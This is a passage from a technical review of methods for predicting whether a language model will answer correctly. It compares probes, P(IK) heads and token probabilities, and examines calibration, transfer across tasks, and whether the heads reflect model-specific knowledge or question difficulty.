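The biggest gaps between probes and token probabilities are on Winobias, and training may explain much of them. Models tend to make mistakes there when the correct answer goes against a gender stereotype. A probe trained on about 1,500 graded answers could learn to recognise those sentences, but raw token probabilities are computed without the grades.

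### Controlling for output confidence

Another approach is to measure how much of a probe's signal remains after removing what the output probabilities can predict. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) did this for single tokens of Wikipedia text, with probes that used hidden states to predict the model's loss on the actual next token.

Carmichael ranked the tokens by probe score and by loss, then used a linear fit to subtract the part of each ranking that two control variables predicted. The controls were the probability of the model's most likely next token and the length of the hidden-state vector. The correlation between the remainders is called a partial correlation.

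For GPT-2 124M, a small model from 2019, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289, a drop of 44%. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Adding the entropy of the next-token distribution as a third control lowered GPT-2's correlation further, to 0.211.

The remaining signal also varied a lot between models. The partial correlation was 0.313 for Mistral 7B but 0.091 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. An untrained probe can score nearly 0.15 on some models.

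These figures are for single tokens, not whole questions. A token can have a high loss because the text could have continued in many ways, so we can't infer from the 60% how much a P(IK) head would lose under similar controls. Carmichael did test Wikipedia-trained probes on question answering. When the probes flagged 20% of cases, they caught about one in eight of the confident errors that an output-confidence monitor had missed. Flagging 20% at random would catch about one in five of those errors, so this result is weak evidence that the probes help.

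### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives both methods the same information. A question-only head should be compared with the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer, since those are the only answer probabilities available before the model starts answering. The model computes them from its final hidden state at the end of the question, so a head that uses that same state has access to all the information they contain. If the head does worse, the cause must be its training or its simple form.

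An answer-aware head should be compared with the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. The head does not automatically have access to these probabilities, because the model uses the hidden state at "Jefferson" to predict the next token and computed the probability of "Jefferson" one position earlier.

Both methods should also learn from the same labels. If a head learns from 10,000 graded answers, the researchers should use the same 10,000 to fit a predictor that takes the token probabilities as input. Otherwise, the head may score higher because it has learned which questions tend to be hard.

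Finally, both scores need recalibrating before anyone compares their Brier scores, as Yang and colleagues did for stated confidence and their version of P(True). Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, show exactly what this can fix. Let $P$ be the original score, $\tau(P)$ the recalibrated score, and $q(P)$ the true success rate among answers with that score. The Brier score is then

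$$L = N + I + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tau(P) - q(P))^2\big]$$

$N$ is the randomness that would remain even with the best possible use of all available inputs. $I$ is the variation in the chance of success among answers with the same score. Recalibration can reduce only the last term.

Suppose half of a test set resembles the Washington question, with an expected accuracy of 0.95, and half resembles the Jefferson question, with 0.50. If the score is the probability of the most likely string, it is 0.50 for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The overall success rate is 0.725, so recalibration changes every score to 0.725 and lowers the Brier score to 0.199. Of that, 0.149 is unavoidable noise. The other 0.051 is $I$, which only a method that can tell the two kinds of question apart can remove. A fair test of a head therefore measures how much of $I$ the head removes.

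Most studies don't meet all these conditions. Orgad and colleagues scored the same answers with every method but trained only the probe. Gekhman and colleagues also compared the probe with token probabilities and P(True) on the same question-answer pairs, and again only the probe learned from labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction fitted to 50 examples, well above that of the answer's log probability. This suggests that a head can beat an untrained score with very little data, but not that it would beat a trained one.

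### Tests with the same labels

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline. They trained five logistic regressions, one each on the answer's identity, its length and format, its text, the question's text, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another logistic regression combined the five predictions. They then added a linear probe's prediction as a sixth input and measured how much the AUROC rose.

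They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue identifier. The other task was multiple choice. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the proportional fall in $1 - \text{AUROC}$ when the probe is added to the baseline. This quantity is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that a score puts in the wrong order.

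| Model | Task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both | Fall in misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 14% |
| Llama | Recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 14% |
| Qwen | Multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 16% |
| Llama | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 17% |

The probe has a much higher AUROC on recall than on multiple choice, but adding it to the baseline raises the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004 on recall, compared with 0.028 to 0.039 on multiple choice. The gain on recall is small because the baseline is already close to perfect there. On both tasks, adding the probe removes roughly one in six or seven of the baseline's ranking errors.

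The recall task is unusual, though, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if it contained an identifier that did not exist. A real identifier for the wrong technique could count as correct. The identifier alone gave Qwen an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice results are more relevant to self-knowledge heads, but they depend on the kind of probe. When the researchers replaced Qwen's linear probe with a small neural network, the gain on multiple choice fell from 0.029 to 0.005, and they could no longer rule out a gain of zero.

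Li and colleagues measured only ranking. Dey and colleagues compared Brier scores for four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and school science questions from ARC. One group of predictors used the probabilities of all the answer options and which option was chosen. Another group also used hidden states. Both groups learned from the same labels.

Hidden states clearly improved the Brier score in two of the eight comparisons, both on BoolQ, by 0.008 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. The other six results were too uncertain to show whether hidden states helped or hurt. For ARC, the researchers trained on the easy questions and tested on the hard ones, so BoolQ is the better test of performance on questions like those used in training.

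*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for a different target. Its probes predict whether a model will be misled by shortcuts in physics problems. A predictor fitted to entropy had an AUROC of 0.727, and the probe's was 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The probe had a slightly better Brier score (0.204 compared with 0.214), but entropy had a lower ECE. With only 135 groups of problems, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for either method.

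Neither Li and colleagues nor Dey and colleagues tested a question-only head on open-ended questions, the setting P(IK) was designed for. Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question give a rough idea of how such a head would perform. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.74, well below the 0.85 for the minimum token probability over the exact answer. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe was slightly ahead, at 0.76 compared with 0.74. The probe was trained on graded answers but, unlike the token probabilities, couldn't draw on the answer being judged. The token probabilities are available only after the model has written its answer, which is too late for software that needs to decide whether to answer at all.

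## Do the heads work on new kinds of question?

Held-out trivia tests a head only on questions like those in its training set. Software that uses the head will also receive maths problems, programming tasks and questions about documents. Ranking often carries over to new kinds of question, at least among factual ones, but calibration usually doesn't.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of whether the heads work on new kinds of question. They trained one head for their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a story passage. They tested both heads on all four tasks and on the school maths problems in GSM8K, which neither head was trained on.

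| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

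The trivia head ranked arithmetic problems even better than trivia questions, but the arithmetic set mixes 19 kinds of problem, from "What is 4 plus 9?" to $622 \times 363 - 596$, so a head that tracks difficulty only roughly could rank them well. Its probabilities were much less accurate than its ranking. The Brier score was 0.194, and training on arithmetic cut it to 0.042. The AUROC had little room to improve, so much of that gain probably came from better calibration.

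On LAMBADA, the trivia head failed at both. Its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5, because it gave low scores to nearly every passage. A head that always predicted 0.2 would score 0.43 if the model knew 65% of the answers. The missing word often appears earlier in the passage. In one example, the answer is "Gloria" and a character has already mentioned her. A head trained on trivia learns to predict whether the model can recall a fact, which may have little to do with finding a name in the passage.

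Kadavath and colleagues found that the head trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Larger models had higher AUROCs on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, so heads may get better at ranking questions the model can answer above those it can't as models grow.

### Correcting for a changed success rate

Ranking can transfer without calibration because a head's probability depends partly on how often the model was right in the training data. Let $h$ be the hidden state and $\pi$ the model's success rate on the training questions. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right:

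$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid h)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid h)} = \frac{P(h \mid \text{right})}{P(h \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right measures how typical this hidden state is of questions the model gets right, compared with those it gets wrong. Suppose this factor stays the same on a new task, but the success rate changes to $\pi'$. We can then divide the head's odds by the old success odds and multiply by the new ones. In terms of log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a score $s$ becomes $s'$, where

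$$\text{logit}(s') = \text{logit}(s) - \text{logit}(\pi) + \text{logit}(\pi')$$

A head trained where the model was right 60% of the time might give a score of 0.80. The score corresponds to odds of 4, and the training success rate to odds of 1.5, so the evidence from the hidden state alone multiplies the odds by $4/1.5 = 2.67$. If the model is right only 20% of the time on the new task, the starting odds are 0.25. The corrected odds are $2.67 \times 0.25 = 0.67$, which is a probability of 0.40.

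The correction assumes that the head was calibrated on the old task and that only the proportions of right and wrong answers may differ on the new one. The hidden states for questions the model gets right must have the same distribution on both tasks, and so must those for questions it gets wrong. This second assumption is strong when the tasks are as different as trivia and story completion. The correction also adds the same amount to every log-odds, so the order of the scores doesn't change. It could have raised the trivia head's low scores on LAMBADA, but the AUROC would still have been 0.606.

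The correction can even make a good head worse. Suppose half of the training questions are about famous people, and the model is expected to answer 90% of them correctly. The other half are about obscure people, and the expected figure is 30%. The overall success rate is 60%, and the head correctly predicts 0.9 for the famous people and 0.3 for the obscure ones. If 90% of the new questions are about obscure people, the success rate falls to 36%, but the head's predictions are still exactly right. The formula would count the difficulty of the new questions twice, lowering the predictions to 0.77 and 0.14, for an average of 0.20.

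A safer method is to grade some answers to the new questions and choose the constant that makes the average prediction match the observed accuracy. In the example with famous and obscure people, that constant is zero. When the assumptions behind the Bayes correction hold, this method gives the same result as the formula. It adds little work, because someone has to grade answers anyway to estimate the new success rate. With 100 graded answers and a success rate of 20%, the standard error of that estimate is 4 percentage points.

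### Transfer within and across subjects

Yang and colleagues tested calibration more broadly. They trained linear probes on each of their seven datasets and tested them on all the others. They also trained one on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. The table gives some of the Brier scores against expected accuracy. "Test dataset" means the probe was trained on questions from the same source as the test questions.

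| Model | Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.114 |
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.115 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.130 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Test dataset | 0.110 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.241 | 0.127 | 0.126 |
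| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.216 | 0.518 | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | Test dataset | 0.116 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
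| gpt-oss-20b | Test dataset | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.088 |

The worst results come from moving a probe from GSM8K, where the models are right at least 93% of the time, to SimpleQA, where they are right 2% to 4% of the time. For gpt-oss, the Brier score of 0.863 is about what a head would get by predicting 0.93 on questions the model always gets wrong. The correction for the success rate would turn a prediction of 0.93 into 0.02, and predicting 0.02 for every SimpleQA question would score below 0.04. Most of this failure therefore comes from using GSM8K's success rate on SimpleQA, which is easy to fix, although the fix wouldn't identify the few questions the model can answer.

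Probes trained on TriviaQA did worse on SimpleQA than always predicting zero. Their Brier scores were 0.040 for Olmo, 0.059 for Qwen and 0.089 for gpt-oss. If a model's accuracy on a question is $\mu$, predicting zero has an error of $\mu^2$, which is never more than $\mu$. The Brier score for always predicting zero therefore can't exceed the model's average accuracy, which was 0.019 for Olmo, 0.031 for Qwen and 0.039 for gpt-oss. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well between datasets in the same domain, which is too generous for factual questions.

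Transfer between maths datasets was better, but it varied a lot by model. Probes trained on the MATH competition problems scored 0.038, 0.041 and 0.032 on GSM8K, close to the scores of probes trained on GSM8K itself. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen's MATH probe scored 0.077, compared with about 0.11 for always predicting Qwen's average accuracy there. The probe was therefore still useful on a dataset where the model's success rate was 21% instead of 83%. But the MATH probe for gpt-oss scored 0.253 on AIME, worse than random guessing at 0.237. Neither AIME result is very precise, because there were only 90 test problems.

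Some of the good scores in the table are weak evidence that a probe works on new kinds of question. The TriviaQA probe for gpt-oss had a Brier score of 0.027 on GSM8K, slightly better than the probe trained on GSM8K. Always predicting the average accuracy would also score about 0.027, so the trivia probe only had to predict a high chance of success on nearly every problem. Yang and colleagues report only Brier scores for transferred probes, so we can't tell from their results how many of the probes with bad scores still ranked the questions well.

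### One trivia direction on six models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured ranking directly. They trained a difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA for each of their six models and tested it on five other datasets. Three were factual, covering notable people's birth years, the countries cities are in, and the countries that won Olympic gold medals. The other two were simple arithmetic and GSM8K. The table gives AUROCs. The last three rows are averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores. The assessor, also trained on TriviaQA, is a logistic regression on embeddings of the question text.

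| Model or method | TriviaQA | Cities | People | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
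| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| Direction, average | 0.776 | 0.842 | 0.749 | 0.665 | 0.834 | 0.557 |
| Assessor, average | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.444 | 0.575 |
| Stated confidence, average | 0.572 | 0.631 | 0.577 | 0.553 | 0.612 | 0.543 |

The direction transferred well to questions about people, cities and arithmetic, and less well to questions about medals. On GSM8K its accuracy was close to chance, and training on more trivia questions didn't help.

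The assessor did better on familiar questions and worse on new ones. On TriviaQA, it beat the direction for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and a second assessor, based on decision trees, beat the direction for all six models. But the logistic assessor, which had learned from trivia questions, ranked arithmetic questions slightly worse than chance, with an average AUROC below 0.5. An assessor may rely on the topics and wording of its training questions, which are little help on a new dataset.

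The direction also lost some comparisons on new datasets. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the direction had 0.835. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the direction as the strongest method on medals, but the assessor beat it for Qwen (0.622 to 0.586) and was within 0.01 of the direction for Mistral. On GSM8K, the direction was ahead for only two of the six models, by about 0.02 each time.

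The results on birth-year questions suggest that what transfers may be a direction that tracks how well known a person or place is. For Mistral, the right answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and among the lowest-scoring wrong answers was one where the model had replied that it didn't know. Such a direction would work on most factual datasets, but it wouldn't help with a word problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends. Whether it measures the model's own knowledge or only the subject's fame is a separate question.

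The researchers also trained a direction on each dataset separately. Only some of these transferred well. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to orthogonal to one another. The exceptions were cities and people, whose directions were also closer to the trivia direction. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$ in size, so unrelated directions would be nearly orthogonal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some directions capture cues specific to one dataset. That fits the poor transfer, although orthogonal directions can still give related scores.

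TriviaQA covers many subjects, which may be why its direction transferred best overall. Orgad and colleagues likewise found that their answer-aware probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills.

### No signal, or a signal that does not transfer?

A head may fail on a new task because the hidden states there contain nothing that predicts success, or because they contain a signal that the head wasn't trained to detect. Training a new head on that task can help distinguish between these explanations.

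Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues classified GSM8K problems as solved or unsolved using a direction and cut-off fitted to trivia, with an accuracy of 0.50. When they fitted both to GSM8K instead, the accuracy rose to between 0.65 and 0.67. These accuracies seem to give solved and unsolved problems equal weight, since the weakest model solved only 10.7% of the problems and always predicting failure would otherwise score 0.89. With equal weighting, 0.50 is chance, so the higher accuracy after fitting to GSM8K shows some signal, though a weak one.

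Using the best layer for trivia understated how well the trivia directions transferred to GSM8K. Llama 3.3 70B's direction had an AUROC of 0.499 on GSM8K at layer 76, the best layer for trivia, but 0.625 at layer 32. With the best layer for GSM8K, AUROCs ranged from 0.548 to 0.678 across the six models, though choosing the layer this way slightly inflates them.

The six models solved between 11% and 44% of GSM8K, while Yang and colleagues' three models solved at least 93%. The six probably answered without writing out their working. Yang and colleagues trained probes on competition maths, and the probes' predictions had rank correlations with expected accuracy of 0.65 for Olmo, 0.71 for Qwen and 0.54 for gpt-oss. Hidden states from before the answer can therefore carry a fairly strong signal about success in maths, even though a direction learned from trivia doesn't pick it up.

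The signal is even clearer on simple arithmetic. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) describes a question-only probe trained on 2,000 arithmetic problems, of which the model got 400 wrong. The probe's cross-validated AUROC was 0.93. As with the 2022 arithmetic set, part of that score may come from recognising which kinds of problem are hard.

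Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same pattern with answer-aware probes, which judge whether a supplied answer is right rather than predict the model's own success. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probes trained on the same dataset detected correctness from the hidden states with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. When the researchers tested probes on a different dataset from the one used in training, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66.

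A retrained probe can fail even when the model has a signal. Qwen's probe that failed on GPQA was trained on only 348 questions, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports a case where a small neural network found a signal that a linear probe largely missed. Retraining can also make the original signal look stronger than it was. The 2022 training changed the whole model, so the rise in AUROC on LAMBADA from 0.606 to 0.853 may partly reflect newly learned features.

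### Training on mixed tasks

One remedy is to train a single head on many tasks, which works well for the tasks in the mixture. The 2022 head trained on four tasks was much better than the trivia head on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python, and no worse on trivia. Yang and colleagues' mixed probes scored about as well on TriviaQA and GSM8K as the separate probes did. Someone who knows which tasks to expect can therefore use one head for all of them.

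But most of these gains aren't transfer, because the heads were also trained on the test task. In the 2022 table, only GSM8K tests whether training on a mixture helps on a new task. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 with the trivia head to 0.752 with the mixed head, though the mixture included the closely related task of arithmetic. The trivia head had been mostly underconfident on GSM8K, and the mixed head was overconfident. The Brier score fell from 0.200 to 0.121, but this is hard to interpret. The model fails most of these problems, so low predictions score well whether or not the head can tell the problems apart.

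Yang and colleagues' scores only partly support their claim that mixing training datasets generally makes probes more robust within the domains covered. On MATH-500, adding TriviaQA to the GSM8K training set made the probe worse for all three models, and raised Qwen's Brier score from 0.068 to 0.138. On SimpleQA, the mixed probe was clearly better than the TriviaQA probe only for gpt-oss. On AIME, it beat both single-dataset probes for every model. On MMLU, it was worse than both for Olmo and Qwen, but for gpt-oss it beat both, as well as the probe trained on MMLU. A mixture of two datasets may be too narrow for a probe to learn anything general.

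Cho and colleagues trained linear probes on several datasets jointly and got AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. This suggests that one probe can serve several datasets even if probes trained on each alone don't transfer. But a probe doesn't need to transfer to a dataset if its training included examples from that dataset. A stricter test would leave one whole kind of task out of training at a time. For question-only heads, the GSM8K result from 2022 is still one of the few examples.

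For now, collecting graded answers from the new task is the more dependable remedy. About a hundred are enough to correct the average prediction, and a few hundred may be enough to find a new direction if the signal is strong. If even a new head can't rank the questions, its predictions should stay close to the average success rate.

### Familiar questions with added text

Accompanying text can also make a question unfamiliar to the head. Kadavath and colleagues trained their heads on questions without supporting documents, then tested them on questions with documents added. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the head gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

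They repeated this with TriviaQA questions and the Wikipedia articles that come with them, cutting long articles to 7,000 tokens. Average P(IK) rose, and it rose more for shorter articles, where the answer is presumably easier to find. The change is in the right direction, but checking whether 78% was the right number would require comparing P(IK) with the model's accuracy when it has the article. The trivia test also used only relevant articles, so a head that raised its score for any added text could have passed it.

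To address this last problem, the researchers added worked solutions to GSM8K questions as hints, cutting some off partway through. P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution, and it rose more consistently for the head trained on four tasks than for the trivia head. A complete hint includes the final answer, so the model only has to copy it.

They then used the four-task head to compare good hints with bad and irrelevant ones. The bad hints were the model's own worked solutions that had ended in a wrong answer, and the irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems. Bad hints gave lower P(IK) scores than good ones but still partly misled the head. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). The head was therefore not just responding to the amount of text, and to some extent it distinguished text that would help from text that wouldn't.

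Liu, Jain and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA questions with three kinds of document (*LLM Microscope*, October 2025). Correct documents contained the answer. In incorrect documents, a language model had replaced every mention of the answer with a wrong alternative. Irrelevant documents came from other questions. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 71% without a document, 89% with a correct one, 36% with an incorrect one and 58% with an irrelevant one. The order was nearly the same for the other models, and both incorrect and irrelevant documents reduced accuracy for all six. A good P(IK) head would therefore have to lower its prediction sharply for a document that is on topic but false.

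Liu and colleagues tested a score calculated from the model's internal activity while it answered, rather than a trained head. They measured how closely the hidden states of the answer match the parts of the document that the model attends to most, then subtracted a measure of how much the feed-forward blocks change the model's next-token predictions. They take this change as a sign that the model is using stored knowledge. For each question, they checked whether the correct document scored higher than a bad one.

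| Comparison, averaged over four models | Internal score | Confidence stated before answering | Confidence stated after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document scored above incorrect | 79.2% | 21.4% | 19.9% |
| Correct document scored above irrelevant | 84.3% | 78.6% | 65.9% |

Ties counted as failures, and a model may well have stated the same confidence with both documents, which would explain why the 20% figures for stated confidence are worse than guessing. Stated confidence was much better at separating correct documents from irrelevant ones. For Qwen 2.5 3B, confidence stated after answering scored 88.5% on that comparison, compared with 70.6% for the internal score.

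The internal score is available only after the model has answered, and it compares two documents for the same question instead of giving a probability of success. It shows that a model's internal activity differs between true and false documents, but a question-only head would have to detect that difference before the model answers and from a single document. That may be impossible when the model has no relevant knowledge. If the model has never learned where the rodeo hall of fame is, a false article that places it in Wyoming will look just as useful as the real one that places it in Idaho.

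## Do the heads read the model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty?

A self-knowledge head could score well by detecting something about its particular model, such as whether the model has recalled a fact, or by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues raised the second possibility in a footnote to their 2022 paper. If difficulty fully explains the head's scores, they are not evidence that models know what they know, and one separate predictor could replace the heads of many models.

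A head trained on one model's graded answers can learn that this model is good at geography and bad at sport. Its predictions are then specific to the model, but any software that can recognise a question about sport could learn the same thing from the same labels. Researchers can show that a head reads the model's own knowledge only if, with the same labels, the model's hidden states predict its success better than another model's hidden states do.

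### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. They pretrained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality set of web text. They then trained a separate P(IK) head for each model on TriviaQA. The models mostly got the same questions right, so the researchers looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

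| Which model answered correctly | Mean score from A's head | Mean score from B's head |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Model B alone | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. If both heads had learned only how hard questions are in general, they would have favoured the same questions, so the predictions were slightly specific to each model. But B's head could have achieved this without reading what B knows about each question. B's web text probably covered different subjects, and the head could have learned from B's labels which subjects those were.

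The second experiment comes closer to the stricter comparison. The researchers trained four heads, pairing each starting model with each model's labels.

| Labels from | AUROC, starting from A | AUROC, starting from B | Brier score, starting from A | Brier score, starting from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8631 | 0.1491 | 0.1497 |
| B | 0.8460 | 0.8717 | 0.1582 | 0.1443 |

Starting from B helped with B's labels, but starting from A didn't help with A's, possibly because B is a better starting point in general. Suppose that starting from B adds $g$ to the AUROC, and starting from the model that produced the labels adds $s$. Then B's lead on its own labels is $s + g = 0.0257$, and A's lead on its own labels is $s - g = 0.0002$, so $s$ and $g$ are both about 0.013. On this reading, each model has a small advantage on its own labels, but B's general advantage nearly cancels A's.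 Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging. Confirming an effect as small as 0.013 would take several training runs.

### Predictors that work across models

Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that one model can predict another model's errors better than the other model can. After training, Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B had for its own. Classifiers trained on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of text produced by separate software) did about as well as the researchers' probe on the frozen model.

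They also tested how much a head can learn from the question alone. They kept the original labels but replaced every answer in the training set with a wrong one, so the only thing a head could learn was which questions the model tends to get wrong. A head trained this way did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than a head trained on the real answers. The better heads must therefore also have learned to judge answers. This makes the Mistral result limited evidence about self-knowledge, since a stronger model may simply know more of the right answers.

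In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in some tests by hiding the answer. They fine-tuned language models with LoRA adapters to predict whether a named model would correctly answer MMLU exam questions. The table gives AUROCs for two large models.

| Model whose success is predicted | Model making the prediction | Question only | Question and answer |
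|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor for both models when the answer was visible, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to its greater knowledge. The two predictors were close when they saw only the question. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They emphasise accuracy, which was 77.6% for Llama predicting itself and 78.2% for Qwen predicting Llama. But AUROC is the better measure here, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU correctly and always predicting success would be just as accurate.

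When the predictors see only the question, the calculation used for the 2022 models gives a home advantage of about 0.012 for this pair, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two other pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each figure is about the size of the sampling error or smaller, so none is convincing alone, but all three are positive and similar to the 0.013 from 2022. When the predictors also see the answer, the home advantage falls to between −0.01 and −0.02, which would fit Kadavath and colleagues' suggestion that models find their own mistakes plausible.

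On exam questions, any advantage a model has in predicting its own correctness is small compared with what models have in common. Xiao and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight models, and it beat predictors trained on a single model's answers by 0.041 AUROC on average. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

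*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) transfers probes between models in a different way, by converting the models' hidden states to common coordinates so that a probe fitted on one model can be applied to another. After the first 128 tokens of a solution to a competition maths problem, a transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.780, only 0.038 below that of a probe fitted directly on the model being tested. This suggests that models represent likely success in similar ways. The transferred probe still reads the hidden states of the model whose success it predicts, so the result isn't evidence against self-knowledge.

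### Clues in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a predictor can perform using only the question. They trained a classifier on question embeddings from sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter model, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier is an assessor because it doesn't use Llama's hidden states. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

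They describe three shortcuts that make this possible:

- Some questions have several right answers but only one in the answer key. Daniel Bernoulli worked in more than one field, for example, but the key lists only physics. The predictor can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.
- Success rates differ by subject, so recognising the subject is often enough for a fair guess.
- Questions with two options are easier to get right by chance than open-ended ones.

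On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the assessor reached 0.826 and a neural network reading Llama's hidden states reached 0.888. When the test questions came from subjects not in the training set, the assessor fell to 0.576 and the hidden-state head to 0.703, so the head's lead doubled from about 0.06 to 0.13. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia directions showed a similar pattern. They scored lower than assessors on familiar questions but usually higher on new ones.

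Seo and colleagues use this difference to measure the model's self-awareness. The difference probably overstates it, because an embedding model that small will miss some features of a question that an 8-billion-parameter model detects, so some of the 0.13 may still be information about the question. A fairer comparison would use another language model of similar size.

The researchers also found that token probabilities can work better than a head on new subjects. They asked Llama to answer in one word and used its highest probabilities for the first token as a score. On the new ParaRel subjects, this score had an AUROC of 0.731 and the hidden-state head had 0.703, although the head had done far better on familiar subjects. A trained head can learn to rely on the subject of the question even when it has access to useful information about the model, because the subject was a good predictor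 in training.

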